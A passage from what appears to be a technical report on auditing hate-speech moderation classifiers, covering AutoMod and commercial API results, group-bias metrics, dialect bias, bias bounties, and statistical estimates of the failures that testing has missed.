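| SBIC | Real social media posts | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | Examples written to fool a classifier | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written implicit hate and harmless text | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Real tweets | 6% | 3% |
| All four | | 22% | 16% |

On DynaHate, AutoMod flagged hateful and permitted messages equally often, so its flags did not help distinguish between them. Vidgen's team had designed those examples to challenge a different model, which suggests that AutoMod shares some of that model's weaknesses. The SBIC result is harder to excuse because the auditors counted a post as hateful only if every annotator had found it offensive.

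On the Implicit Hate Corpus, AutoMod caught 5.3% of hateful tweets at its lowest active level and 6.4% at its highest, so a streamer could not have caught many more by changing the level.

To find out what AutoMod was responding to, Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive messages that it had missed, none of which contained a slur. They replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur for the same group and sent the messages again. The system caught all 110 because of the slurs, though the hidden blocklist, rather than AutoMod's model, may have caught some of them.

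The researchers also tested AutoMod on harmless sentences. They chose 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had GPT-4o use them in educational, empowering or neutral sentences, such as one saying that LGBTQ people should live freely. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of these at its middle level and 98.5% at its highest. Twitch's guidelines allow some otherwise banned words when the speaker clearly means them in an empowering or affectionate way, and the results show that AutoMod applies this exception very badly. The percentages are not estimates of its usual false positive rate, because every sentence contained a phrase likely to trigger it. A moderator can release a held message, but the live conversation may have moved on by then.

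AutoMod also caught far fewer sensitive phrases when their spelling was changed in simple ways. It still recognised nearly all the disguised versions of a few very common slurs, so testing only the best-known slurs would have overestimated how well it handled altered spelling.

To test whether AutoMod considers the rest of the conversation, Shukla and colleagues sent 100 hateful messages on their own, then sent them again mixed with 100 harmless ones. AutoMod blocked the same 35 both times, and changing the order of the messages made no difference. They conclude that AutoMod ignores context. That may be true, but a system that understood context would probably also have blocked the same messages both times, because unrelated harmless messages don't make a hateful one acceptable. Placing the same ambiguous reply in two different threads would be a better test.

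The researchers also gave Twitch's guidelines to seven open language models and asked them to judge 10,000 messages, half of them hateful. The models caught 72% to 86% of the hateful messages, compared with 24% for AutoMod, but their F1 scores imply that they wrongly flagged roughly 20% to 37% of permitted messages, compared with about 17% for AutoMod. The language models were clearly better at telling the two kinds of message apart, but most would have held up more legitimate chat. Unlike AutoMod, they also didn't have to keep up with a live conversation.

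### Separating a bad threshold from a bad model

Commercial services that return scores allow a more detailed diagnosis than AutoMod, which gives outsiders only a decision. Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw runs. They used four datasets, each with equal numbers of hateful and permitted posts.

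For each service, they calculated error rates at a chosen threshold and AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen permitted one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 100%, and random scoring gives 50%. The table shows the results for four of the services on ToxiGen. It leaves out OpenAI, which had the highest AUC (87.2%), because its published error rates on this dataset do not match its published accuracy.

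| Service | AUC | Hateful posts missed | Permitted posts flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 82.9% | 75.4% | 1.2% | 61.6% |
| Amazon | 79.2% | 51.9% | 7.2% | 70.4% |
| Microsoft | 67.0% | 63.9% | 16.4% | 59.8% |
| Google | 65.0% | 35.5% | 39.1% | 62.7% |

Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful posts, but it was better than Amazon at scoring them above permitted ones. Many of the posts it missed therefore scored above most permitted text but below the threshold, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them.

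Changing the threshold could raise accuracy on this balanced dataset from 62% to about 75%. This is a rough estimate that assumes the scores for hateful and permitted posts follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 82.9%, there would then be a threshold at which both error rates were about 25%.

A lower threshold that made both error rates 25% would not necessarily be better for a platform. If 0.5% of its posts were hateful, precision would be about 9% with Perspective's error rates in the table, but 1.5% with both at 25%. The high threshold misses a great deal of hate but produces far fewer mistaken flags for moderators to review, and reducing both problems at once would require a better model.

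Changing the threshold sometimes barely helps. On HateXplain, a dataset of short and mostly explicit posts, Google's AUC was 52.2%, barely better than chance. It missed only 4% of hateful posts because it flagged most posts, including 76.8% of the permitted ones. Raising the threshold would reduce the false positives but increase misses at almost the same rate.

The right threshold can also vary with the type of text. Perspective flagged 3.3% of permitted posts in Civil Comments, a collection of longer comments, but 42.3% in HateXplain. A platform that chose its threshold using one of these datasets could get very different results on posts like those in the other.

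### Groups and words behind the errors

Hartmann and colleagues also compared results for eight groups of people. The services were generally most accurate on posts about women and less accurate on posts about LGBTQ+ people, disabled people and Jewish people, but the gaps depended heavily on the service. On ToxiGen, Microsoft's AUC for posts about LGBTQ+ people was 49%, while OpenAI's was 86%. Google flagged 385 of 400 posts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

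The researchers used a method called SHAP to estimate how much each word in a post contributed to its score. They hid different combinations of the post's words, resubmitted each version and averaged each word's effect. This took more than a million queries and, for Perspective and Microsoft, two weeks of continuous requests.

Group names such as "gay", "Muslim" and "Jews" often pushed harmless posts over the threshold. They made up 26 of the 50 most influential groups of words in Google's false positives. Positive words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the scores of hateful posts that the services missed.

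The researchers applied SHAP only to misclassified posts, which weakens these lists. In datasets about particular groups, the names of those groups would probably rank high anyway. However, a separate test supports their conclusion. In counterfactual pairs that matched a marginalised group with a dominant one, most marginalised groups got higher hate scores on average. The effect was strongest for LGBTQ+ terms and appeared in all five services, though it was weakest overall in OpenAI's.

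Two researchers then read a sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 misses to classify the mistakes. Implicit hate accounted for between 19% and 28% of each service's misses. Harmless sentences that merely named a group accounted for 27% of Microsoft's false positives but only 6% of Perspective's. Slurs were involved in 23% of Perspective's false positives. Two services with similar error rates could therefore need quite different repairs.

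### Whether public test data fits the platform

Some of the apparent errors in these audits are probably correct decisions. Hartmann and colleagues read a sample of the misses and, depending on the service, judged 7% to 12% of them not hateful and were unsure about another 12% to 18%. They also judged 2% to 13% of the false positives to be hateful.

Even an accurate label may not match the platform's policy. SBIC annotators judged whether a post was offensive, while Twitch's rule covers attacks on protected groups. The auditors tried to remove irrelevant posts when they tested individual filters, but they did not relabel all 107,000 comments under Twitch's rules. Relabelling a random sample would show how often the labels and the policy disagree, and the auditor could use that to adjust the overall error rates.

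A public dataset can also make a service look better than it is, because the developer may have trained the model on it. Perspective's AUC was 97.2% on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw itself published, but between 70% and 83% on the other three datasets. Training on the test data could explain part of that gap, but so could the type of text, since Amazon's AUC on Civil Comments was 97.4%. An outsider can't tell these explanations apart without knowing what the developers trained on. Newer test cases avoid the problem, as they do with coded terms.

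The results are also old. The audit of commercial services ended in August 2024 and the Twitch audit in January 2025, and OpenAI's current moderation model has a different name from the one Hartmann and colleagues tested. *Bye Bye Perspective API* comes with an archive of Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still compare its past decisions with those of newer systems after Perspective closes.

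### Services built on language models

Many of the possible replacements for Perspective are language models that compare a post with a written policy. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four moderation systems (OpenAI's moderation service, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard) and four general-purpose models on the 300 posts containing reclaimed slurs from Chance's earlier study. They took the majority view of the community labellers as the correct answer.

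None of the systems agreed closely with the labellers, with kappa between −0.10 and 0.30 across all three slurs. For the n-word, nearly every system agreed with the labellers less often than chance would predict. The labellers had often disagreed with one another, which limited how high even an excellent system could score but doesn't explain the scores below zero.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Its developers built it mainly to judge requests to a chatbot rather than social media posts, so the result is little evidence of how well it does its intended job, but it does show what could happen if a platform reused it on posts without further testing. Llama Guard 3 also flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates, and usually put them in the same "hate" category as derogatory uses.

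OpenAI's service often gave high harassment and hate scores to posts that the labellers considered reclaimed uses, and hate scores near zero to derogatory uses of the b-word. The paper describes the service as a system that returns scores but also reports written explanations from it, so the score-based results are easier to trust than the explanations.

ShieldGemma takes its policy as part of each request, so a tester can change the rule without retraining the model. Chance and Chang added a line to the policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones, and the F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. They attribute the improvement to a general drop in scores rather than a better understanding of the posts, and warn that the system may now miss more real abuse. But scores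 for reclaimed uses fell about twice as far, so the new wording may also have helped the model tell the two apart. Comparing the AUC before and after the change would help settle this, because an equal drop in every score would leave the AUC unchanged.

The open models in the study date from 2024, and 300 posts are too few to compare slurs precisely. An auditor of a newer system would still need to record the exact policy text, because adding a single statement substantially changed ShieldGemma's results.

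## Testing whether errors fall unevenly on groups

The accuracy gaps that Hartmann and colleagues found between groups don't show whether a classifier was flagging harmless posts about a group or missing attacks on it. Testers also have to decide whether "group" means the people a post mentions or the people who wrote it. They usually test the first with group names and the second with dialect.

### Gaps in error rates

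For groups A and B, the basic measures are:

false positive gap = FPR(A) − FPR(B)

false negative gap = FNR(A) − FNR(B)

A classifier satisfies equalised odds if both gaps are zero.

Reporting only false positives or only false negatives can make the worst-served group look like the best-served. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems on the English and multilingual versions of *HateCheck*. The smallest version of Qwen3Guard, a moderation model, flagged 23% of harmless cases in Hindi and 40% to 50% in each of the other ten languages. But it also missed 72% of the implicit hate in Hindi, compared with 15% in English. Qwen3Guard was built to judge requests to chatbots, so these figures are weak evidence of how well it does that job.

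Small samples can also produce gaps by chance. Suppose a classifier's underlying false positive rate is 10% for all ten groups in a test. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that the highest and lowest observed rates would differ by an average of 9.2 percentage points with 100 cases per group, and 4.6 points with 400. A tester can check for this by shuffling the results between groups many times and counting how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the observed one. Cases made from the same template should be kept together in each shuffle.

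A tester needs about 200 cases per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that one group has an error rate of 20% when the others have 10%. If that group's rate is 15%, the tester needs about 800 per group. Each group needs this many permitted cases and this many violating cases.

### Subgroup AUC and its pinned version

Error rates depend on the threshold, so testers also use versions of AUC, which doesn't. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, proposed three versions that compare posts about one group with the "background", meaning all other posts. Take a classifier that gives 12 posts these scores:

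| | Permitted posts | Hateful posts |
|---|---|---|
| Mention Muslims | 0.30, 0.65, 0.75 | 0.80, 0.85, 0.95 |
| Background | 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.90 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags two of the three permitted posts that mention Muslims and none of the other permitted posts. The false positive gap is therefore 67 points. It catches all the hateful posts, so the false negative gap is zero. Each AUC is the share of hateful–permitted pairs in which the hateful post scores higher:

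| Measure | Hateful posts used | Permitted posts used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Mention Muslims | Mention Muslims | 9/9 = 1.00 |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Background | Mention Muslims | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Mention Muslims | Background | 9/9 = 1.00 |

Subgroup AUC is perfect here because the classifier ranks every hateful post about Muslims above every permitted one. BPSN AUC is low because permitted posts about Muslims score as high as hateful posts about other people. A threshold high enough to allow all the permitted posts about Muslims would miss two of the three hateful posts about other people. A low BNSP AUC would instead have pointed to missed attacks on Muslims.

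All three measures can miss a smaller shift in scores that pushes one group's posts over the threshold in use without changing the ranking, so testers should also report the error rates at that threshold.

An earlier measure from the same team, pinned AUC, tried to fit everything into one number. To calculate it, a tester combines the posts about a group with an equally large random sample from the whole test set:

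pinned AUC(g) = AUC(posts about g + equal-sized sample of all posts)

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, showed that pinned AUC is a weighted average of four AUCs, and that the weights change with the share of toxic posts in each group. In one test set, half of the 1,514 comments containing the word "gay" were toxic, and an early version of Perspective had a pinned AUC of 0.87 for that word. When the researchers deleted half of the non-toxic comments containing it, the figure rose to 0.91, so the bias seemed to have shrunk although the model was the same. Real posts about different groups rarely contain equal shares of hate, so pinned AUC is reliable only on balanced test sets.

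Every measure so far depends on the quality of the labels, which may fit some groups' judgements better than others'. For *NLPositionality* (2023), 484 volunteers rated 300 examples from DynaHate. Non-binary volunteers agreed less than volunteers of other genders with both the dataset's labels and the four classifiers tested.

### Counterfactual pairs

Counterfactual pairs isolate the effect of a group's name. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, defined the counterfactual token fairness gap for a text x as

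gap(x) = average over all swapped versions x′ of |f(x) − f(x′)|

where f is the classifier's score. The gap for a dataset is the mean over all texts that contain a group's name. One toxicity model gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02, a gap of 0.96 for that pair.

The team swapped terms from a list of 50 in real comments. They used only comments of up to ten words because swaps in longer texts are less likely to make sense. They focused on non-toxic comments, where the model's average gap was 0.14.

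A swap can change the correct label, in which case the scores should differ. "That's so gay" is a common insult, but "That's so straight" is not. Changing "black power" to "white power" replaces a civil rights slogan with a white supremacist one. Other swaps produce nonsense. Turning "Christians go to church" into a sensible sentence about Jews requires changing "church" as well as "Christians." Someone therefore has to read the pairs, or at least those with the largest score gaps, before counting them as errors.

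A classifier can have a gap of zero and still be wrong. Garg and colleagues built one model that replaces every group's name with the same placeholder. It scored both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" at 0.61, so at a threshold of 0.5 it would flag two harmless sentences instead of one. The gap also doesn't show which group scored higher, so testers should report the average signed difference as well.

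### Seven systems and 125 groups

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, used swaps on a much larger scale. They generated over 1.3 million sentences by combining "all" or "some", one of 125 groups and a set phrase, often followed by a second phrase such as a call for violence. Every group appeared with the same phrases. About 960,000 of the sentences were hateful and the rest were positive or neutral. They scored the sentences with Perspective, moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and four general-purpose models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3).

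Across the seven systems, scores for hateful sentences averaged 0.82 for sexual orientation, 0.79 for race, 0.58 for class and 0.56 for education. Fasching and Lelkes describe these differences as unequal protection. Some of the differences may be correct, because the list of groups includes Ivy League students, anti-vaxxers and Nazis, whom most hate speech policies don't protect. The prompt for the general-purpose models didn't define hate speech, so their answers can't be compared with a policy.

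The researchers also estimated each system's decision boundary, the score at which it switches from allowing a sentence to flagging it. They left out Perspective because it returns only scores.

| System | Estimated decision boundary |
|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 0.40 for every group |
| Mistral moderation | 0.63 for every group |
| Mistral Large | About 0.4 for Christians, 0.5 for Asians and over 0.6 for slurs against Black people |
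| DeepSeek V3 | Mostly 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o | Generally lower, and close to zero for some of the worst slurs |

A uniform boundary doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because the model may score the same phrase differently for different groups. The varying boundaries are harder to interpret because the prompt asked the general-purpose models for a yes-or-no decision and a rating from 1 to 10 in the same answer. Their boundaries therefore show how the decision relates to the rating rather than a threshold that somebody set. A boundary near zero means the model flagged almost every sentence containing the slur. Mistral Large often refused to rate sentences with slurs, which makes its results less certain.

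The systems' approaches differ more clearly on the positive sentences. Mistral's moderation service scored praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99 on average, while OpenAI's scored it 0.03. Mistral's score would be a mistake on a platform that bans only attacks on protected groups, but correct on one that also bans praise for hate groups. On positive sentences without slurs, most systems averaged below 0.02, while Mistral's service and Perspective averaged about 0.1.

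### Dialect

A classifier can also treat groups differently because of how they write, which swapping group names doesn't test. For *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues trained classifiers on two popular collections of labelled tweets. They used word statistics to estimate which tweets were in African American English and which were in English typical of white users. On one collection, the classifier marked 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of the inoffensive tweets in English typical of white users.

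The same classifier was 94% accurate on the African American English tweets and 88% accurate on the other tweets. Annotators had probably labelled most of the African American English tweets offensive, so a model that tended to classify them as offensive usually matched the labels. Someone who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier was biased against the other group instead.

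Some of the bias came from the labels. When Sap and colleagues told annotators a tweet's likely dialect, the share of ratings that called tweets in African American English offensive to someone fell from 42.5% to 33.1%. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber used five datasets rather than two and found the same bias in classifiers trained on each.

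Tweets in two dialects may also differ in what they say. To rule this out, *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) used 20 messages, each written in both standard American English and African American English with the same content. Of 19 language models tested between January and March 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, 18 were more likely to label the African American English versions toxic, and the average gap was 9 percentage points. Twenty pairs are too few to measure the gap precisely, and Törnberg produced the dialect versions by applying a list of grammatical features, which may not match how people really write. Still, the gap ran in the same direction across models from nine organisations, which is strong evidence that the problem persists in newer models.

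Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, tested three small language models on 60 varieties of ten language groups, most of them produced by software. They reported an average "dialectal consistency" of 96%, meaning that a model's accuracy on a dialect was usually close to its accuracy on the standard variety. This result is less reassuring than it appears, because the models matched human toxicity ratings only 49% of the time, and a model can score high on consistency by being wrong equally often on every variety.

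Dialect bias also affects other speakers and other parts of an AI system. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) describes a similar problem for gender-queer people. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, and found that they matched human preferences about 4% less often on African American English texts.

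### Classifiers that detect discrimination

The measures above also apply to fairness classifiers, such as those that check job advertisements, if discriminatory text replaces hate as what the classifier should detect. *Detecting Unintended Social Bias in Toxic Language Datasets* (2022), for example, uses the three AUC measures to assess a model that detects biased comments. If such a model had a low BNSP AUC for disability, it would probably miss discrimination against disabled people.

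Advertisers who want to exclude a group rarely name it. They can use a proxy, a phrase that stands in for age, origin or another protected trait, such as "digital native" for young or "native English speaker" for a person's origins. Proxies work like coded language, with one important difference: the writer may not realise that the phrase excludes anyone. They therefore need the same kind of test set as a dog whistle:

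| Use | Test case | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit exclusion | "Applicants must be under 35" | Violating |
| Proxy | "We want a digital native to join our young team" | Violating, if the policy covers proxies |
| Genuine requirement | "You will need two years' experience of running social media accounts" | Permitted |
| Discussion | A guide that tells employers not to ask for a "digital native" | Permitted |

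The two examples in a counterfactual pair can also differ in legal status. The main US federal law on age discrimination at work protects only people aged 40 or over, so an advertisement that turns away older applicants may be unlawful when one that turns away younger applicants is not. Test writers need legal advice for each country where the classifier will run.

Törnberg's study shows how much a test can miss if it leaves out proxies such as dialect. It asked 19 models to judge whether people described in short texts were hireable. When the texts differed only in the person's name, all 19 models favoured people with typically Black names over those with typically white names, by an average of 3 points. When the texts differed only in dialect, all 19 rated the African American English versions as less hireable, by an average of 31 points. An auditor who tested only names would have concluded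 that the models slightly favoured Black applicants. These models were judging applicants rather than detecting discrimination, but a discrimination detector could similarly pass a test that used only explicit group names and still fail on proxies.

### Bias bounties

A company can also pay outsiders to look for unfair errors, much as software companies pay for reports of security flaws. Twitter ran the first well-known contest of this kind in 2021, on the model that chose how to crop images in feeds. Users had complained in 2020 that the model didn't treat people equally, and Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* says the company's own tests confirmed this.

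Participants received the model's code and had from 30 July to 6 August to submit an entry. Anyone with an account on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, could take part. Twitter wrote a rubric for grading harms, and its rules distinguished between harm arising from an ordinary user's photo and harm that someone could cause on purpose with a specially made image. According to Telangana Today's *Twitter introduces algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021), the top three entries would win $3,500, $1,000 and $500, with $1,000 each for the most innovative and the most generalisable.

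The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, altered computer-generated faces and found that the model favoured those that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Each original face and its altered version formed a visual counterfactual pair.

AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* praised the bounty but criticised its scope. Twitter had opened a relatively unimportant model that outsiders could already test by posting pictures, rather than the one that ranks posts or targets advertisements. The $7,000 in prizes also averaged only $1,400 per winner.

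Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit, later announced a series of ten bounties. The first offered $10,000 in prizes across several skill levels. Participants had to use data from an earlier public red-teaming event to build a model that predicts whether a prompt will lead a language model into problems such as bias or factual errors. Organisers can score such entries automatically, whereas a person had to judge each harm in Twitter's contest. However, a contest with fixed categories is less likely to reveal a harm that nobody has thought of.

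Humane Intelligence closed its last self-hosted bounty in November 2025. According to its *Programs and services*, it is moving the bounty programme to Zindi, a site for data science competitions, partly to standardise scoring and to include more people without advanced degrees.

A bounty on a content classifier would need a rule about what evidence each entry must include. A difference in scores between two sentences could be an accident of wording, so the organiser could require each entry to show the gap across a minimum number of different sentences, all labelled according to the policy.

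### Combined identities and groups not on the list

A classifier can look fair on every group in a test and still treat a combination of groups badly. Suppose its false positive rates are as follows, with equal numbers of posts about each group:

| | Women | Men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| White | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Average | 15% | 15% | |

A classifier's error rate for Black women can be twice that for Black men even when comparing women with men, or Black people with white people, shows no gap. Fasching and Lelkes include Muslims and women in their list of 125 groups, but not Muslim women. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) partly addresses this problem by swapping several identity terms in a text at once.

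Testing every combination of groups is impractical. A list of 125 groups has 7,750 possible pairs, and testing each pair with 200 cases would require 1.55 million labelled examples for each type of error. Testers have to choose which combinations to test, and people from the affected groups can help by saying which ones attract distinct kinds of abuse.

Groups missing from the test's list of names are harder to protect, because a developer may fix errors only for the names on it. Garg and colleagues trained a model to give similar scores to sentences that differed only in which of 35 listed terms they used. The average gap in scores fell from 0.140 to 0.002 on those terms, but only from 0.091 to 0.076 on terms held back from training. An auditor can guard against this by keeping some group names secret and changing them between audits.

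## Estimating what the tests have missed

Testers build a test set from lists of policy clauses, protected groups, languages and ways of disguising a message. A classifier can fail on anything missing from those lists. Statistical methods can help estimate how much the tests have missed, but they rest on assumptions that red-teaming often breaks.

### Coverage grids

A coverage grid has a cell for every combination of policy clause, group, encoding and language. The team marks a cell as covered once it has tests there. The grid grows quickly. Ten clauses, seven groups, 12 encodings (plain wording plus the 11 classes of coded language) and ten languages make 8,400 cells. Twenty violating and 20 permitted cases in each cell would come to 336,000 test cases, about 90 times as many as in *HateCheck*. Testing posts, comments and private messages separately would triple that to more than a million.

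Testers can save work by choosing combinations so that every pair of values, such as an encoding and a language, appears together at least once. This takes at least 120 combinations instead of 8,400, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when a particular clause, encoding and language are combined.

A full grid shows that the team has tested everything it listed. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, reports a coverage score that counts how many of six threat categories an automated attack triggered. An attack could score six out of six and still miss an unlisted seventh category. A grid also counts every cell equally, although a few cells may account for most real posts, so testing 90% of the cells may not cover 90% of the traffic.

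### The chance that the next failure is a new type

Good–Turing estimation lets a team estimate the missing mass, the probability that the next failure will be of a type not seen before, without listing everything that could go wrong. The team sorts the failures it has found into types, counts the types that have appeared exactly once, and divides that count by the total number of failures. If it has found 400 failures of 60 types, and 24 of those types have appeared once, the missing mass is about 24/400, or 6%.

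The reason is that a failure's type would be new to someone who had seen only the other 399 failures if and only if that type appears once among the 400. This is true of 24 of the 400 failures, so another failure drawn in the same way has about a 6% chance of being of a new type.

The algebra gives the same result. Let pᵢ be the probability that a failure belongs to type i, n the number of failures, and f₁ the number of types seen once. Type i appears exactly once with probability npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all types and dividing by n gives

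expected value of f₁/n = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

The right-hand side is also the expected missing mass after n − 1 failures, because (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that type i has not yet appeared and pᵢ is the chance that it appears next. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, because the expected missing mass is smaller after n failures than after n − 1.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* tests it on a simplified version of their problem. In 2,000 simulated messages, 802 keys appeared exactly once, which gives an estimated 40.1% chance that the next message will use a new key. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a new key.

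With only 400 failures, the margin of error matters. If ten types had appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation would put the missing mass between about 3% and 9%. Guarantees that hold for any mix of common and rare types are much weaker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes one from earlier statistical work. For 400 failures, it allows an error of 26 percentage points at 95% confidence, which puts the missing mass only below about 32%.

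### Missing mass and the number of missing types

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to fuzzing, in which software generates huge numbers of inputs to make a program crash. Böhme compares a fuzzer to an ecologist sampling insects in a rainforest. The paper's main hypothesis is that the rare species already found provide almost all the available information about the undiscovered ones.

In one example, Böhme ran a fuzzer on an image-processing program and treated each path through the code as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared only once, so the next input had about a 7 in a million chance of finding a new path. After 24 hours, the chance was 0.8 in a million. No input had crashed the program. Since a crash would have counted as a new species, these figures were also estimated upper limits on the chance that the next input would cause a crash.

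The number of undiscovered types is harder to estimate. Böhme used a formula called Chao1:

estimated total = types found + f₁² / (2f₂)

Here f₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. In the example with 60 failure types, if f₂ is 10, the estimated total is 89. About 29 types would be missing, but together they would account for only 6% of failures.

The same formula gave unsteady results for the image program. It estimated a total of about 6,400 paths after 12 hours and 5,200 after 24 hours, but the fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of the week. A team deciding whether to keep testing should therefore trust estimates of the missing mass more than estimates of the number of missing types.

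### How record-keeping changes the estimate

If a team deletes duplicate failures before counting, every type will appear once and the estimated missing mass will be 100%. Submitting 200 more variations on a known trick will lower the estimate from 6% (24/400) to 4% (24/600), even though the team has learned nothing new. Counting a run of variations as one failure helps prevent this.

The definition of a type matters just as much. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) applied a related measure to data from motion sensors worn during everyday activities. Classifying the data by activity alone gave 14 categories. Adding the sensor's tilt raised that to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. The estimated share of situations with too little data rose each time, although the data had not changed. A red team could count "misses emoji" as one type or count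 each emoji separately. It should decide which before counting and have two people sort a sample independently.

The estimate also leaves out failures that nobody recognises. In *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme points out that statistical guarantees cover only the kinds of error that the checking software can detect. In moderation, people do the checking, and if they don't know a dog whistle, they will label the post permitted and the classifier's miss won't be counted.

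### Whose failures the estimate describes

Good–Turing estimates what the same people or software would find next if they continued in the same way, so Böhme's figures describe what the fuzzer would find. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same formula to beta testing, in which ordinary users try software before its release. If the data include every time a user encounters a bug, the formula estimates the chance that the next user will encounter a bug that testing missed.

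They call the result a conservative upper bound, and they checked it in a simulation with 20 equally common bugs. The table shows averages over many simulated samples.

| User encounters in the sample | Estimated missing mass | True missing mass | Samples in which the estimate was high enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 89% |

The estimate was never too low on average, but in a single sample of 25 or 50 encounters it was too low almost half the time. A team has only one sample, so the estimate isn't a safe upper limit without an added margin of error.

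Testers look for weaknesses they can imagine, ordinary users run into failures by accident, and people trying to evade moderation look for whatever works. Each group produces a different mix of failures, so a missing mass of 6% from red-team failures doesn't mean that 6% of the failures users meet will be new.

To estimate the failures users will encounter, a platform has to find failures in a random sample of live posts, which takes a lot of labelling. The classifier in the earlier example, with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate on traffic that is 0.5% violating, makes about 10,450 errors per million posts. Reviewers would have to label about 38,000 posts to find 400 errors, and about 95% of those errors would be false positives. To find 400 violating posts that the classifier missed, they would have to label about 800,000. Even then, the estimate would soon go out of date if users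 changed their language to avoid the classifier.

### Comparing what two teams found

Two teams can estimate the number of missing types from how much their findings overlap. Suppose team A finds 40 types of failure, team B finds 30, and 12 are the same. Team B found 12 of team A's 40 types, or 30%. If it found 30% of all types, and that came to 30, there must be 100 in total:

estimated total = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

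Together the teams know of 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 types, which leaves 42 undiscovered. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. A version that corrects for small samples gives 97 types in total, with a 95% range of roughly 65 to 130.

The calculation assumes that team B is no more likely to find a type because team A found it. Teams with similar training and ideas will break that assumption. Suppose 100 types really exist, of which 40 are obvious and 60 are obscure:

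| | Types that exist | Team A finds | Team B finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 40 | 32 | 24 | 19 |
| Obscure | 60 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 30 | 20 |

The teams have found as many types as before, but now they have 20 in common, so the estimate is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. They know of 50 types and would conclude that ten are left to find, when 50 are actually left. The overlap is large because both teams found the obvious failures more easily, not because one copied the other.

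The estimate can also be too high. If team A works mainly in English and team B mainly in Arabic, they may share few findings, which raises the estimate even if together they have found nearly everything. The estimate also rises if both teams describe the same failure in different words and nobody notices the match.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) notes that the data cannot show whether the assumption holds. A team can still use the method cautiously. When two similar teams attack the same version of a classifier, the estimate of missing types is likely to be too low. A high estimate is therefore a good reason to keep testing, but a low one is weak evidence that testing is nearly complete.

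*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a related method from software security, which is to plant known flaws and count how many the testers find. A red team could do this by attacking a classifier deliberately trained without, say, examples of hate expressed in emoji. The result would show how well the team finds that kind of weakness, but not how well it finds kinds that nobody thought to plant.

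### A minimum from appeals and reports

Platforms also learn of failures from users, through successful appeals and confirmed reports. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta, reject treating users as the second team and comparing their findings with an internal audit, because an obviously wrong removal is more likely both to be appealed and to be judged wrong in an audit. They call the resulting estimate "unstable to the point of uselessness".

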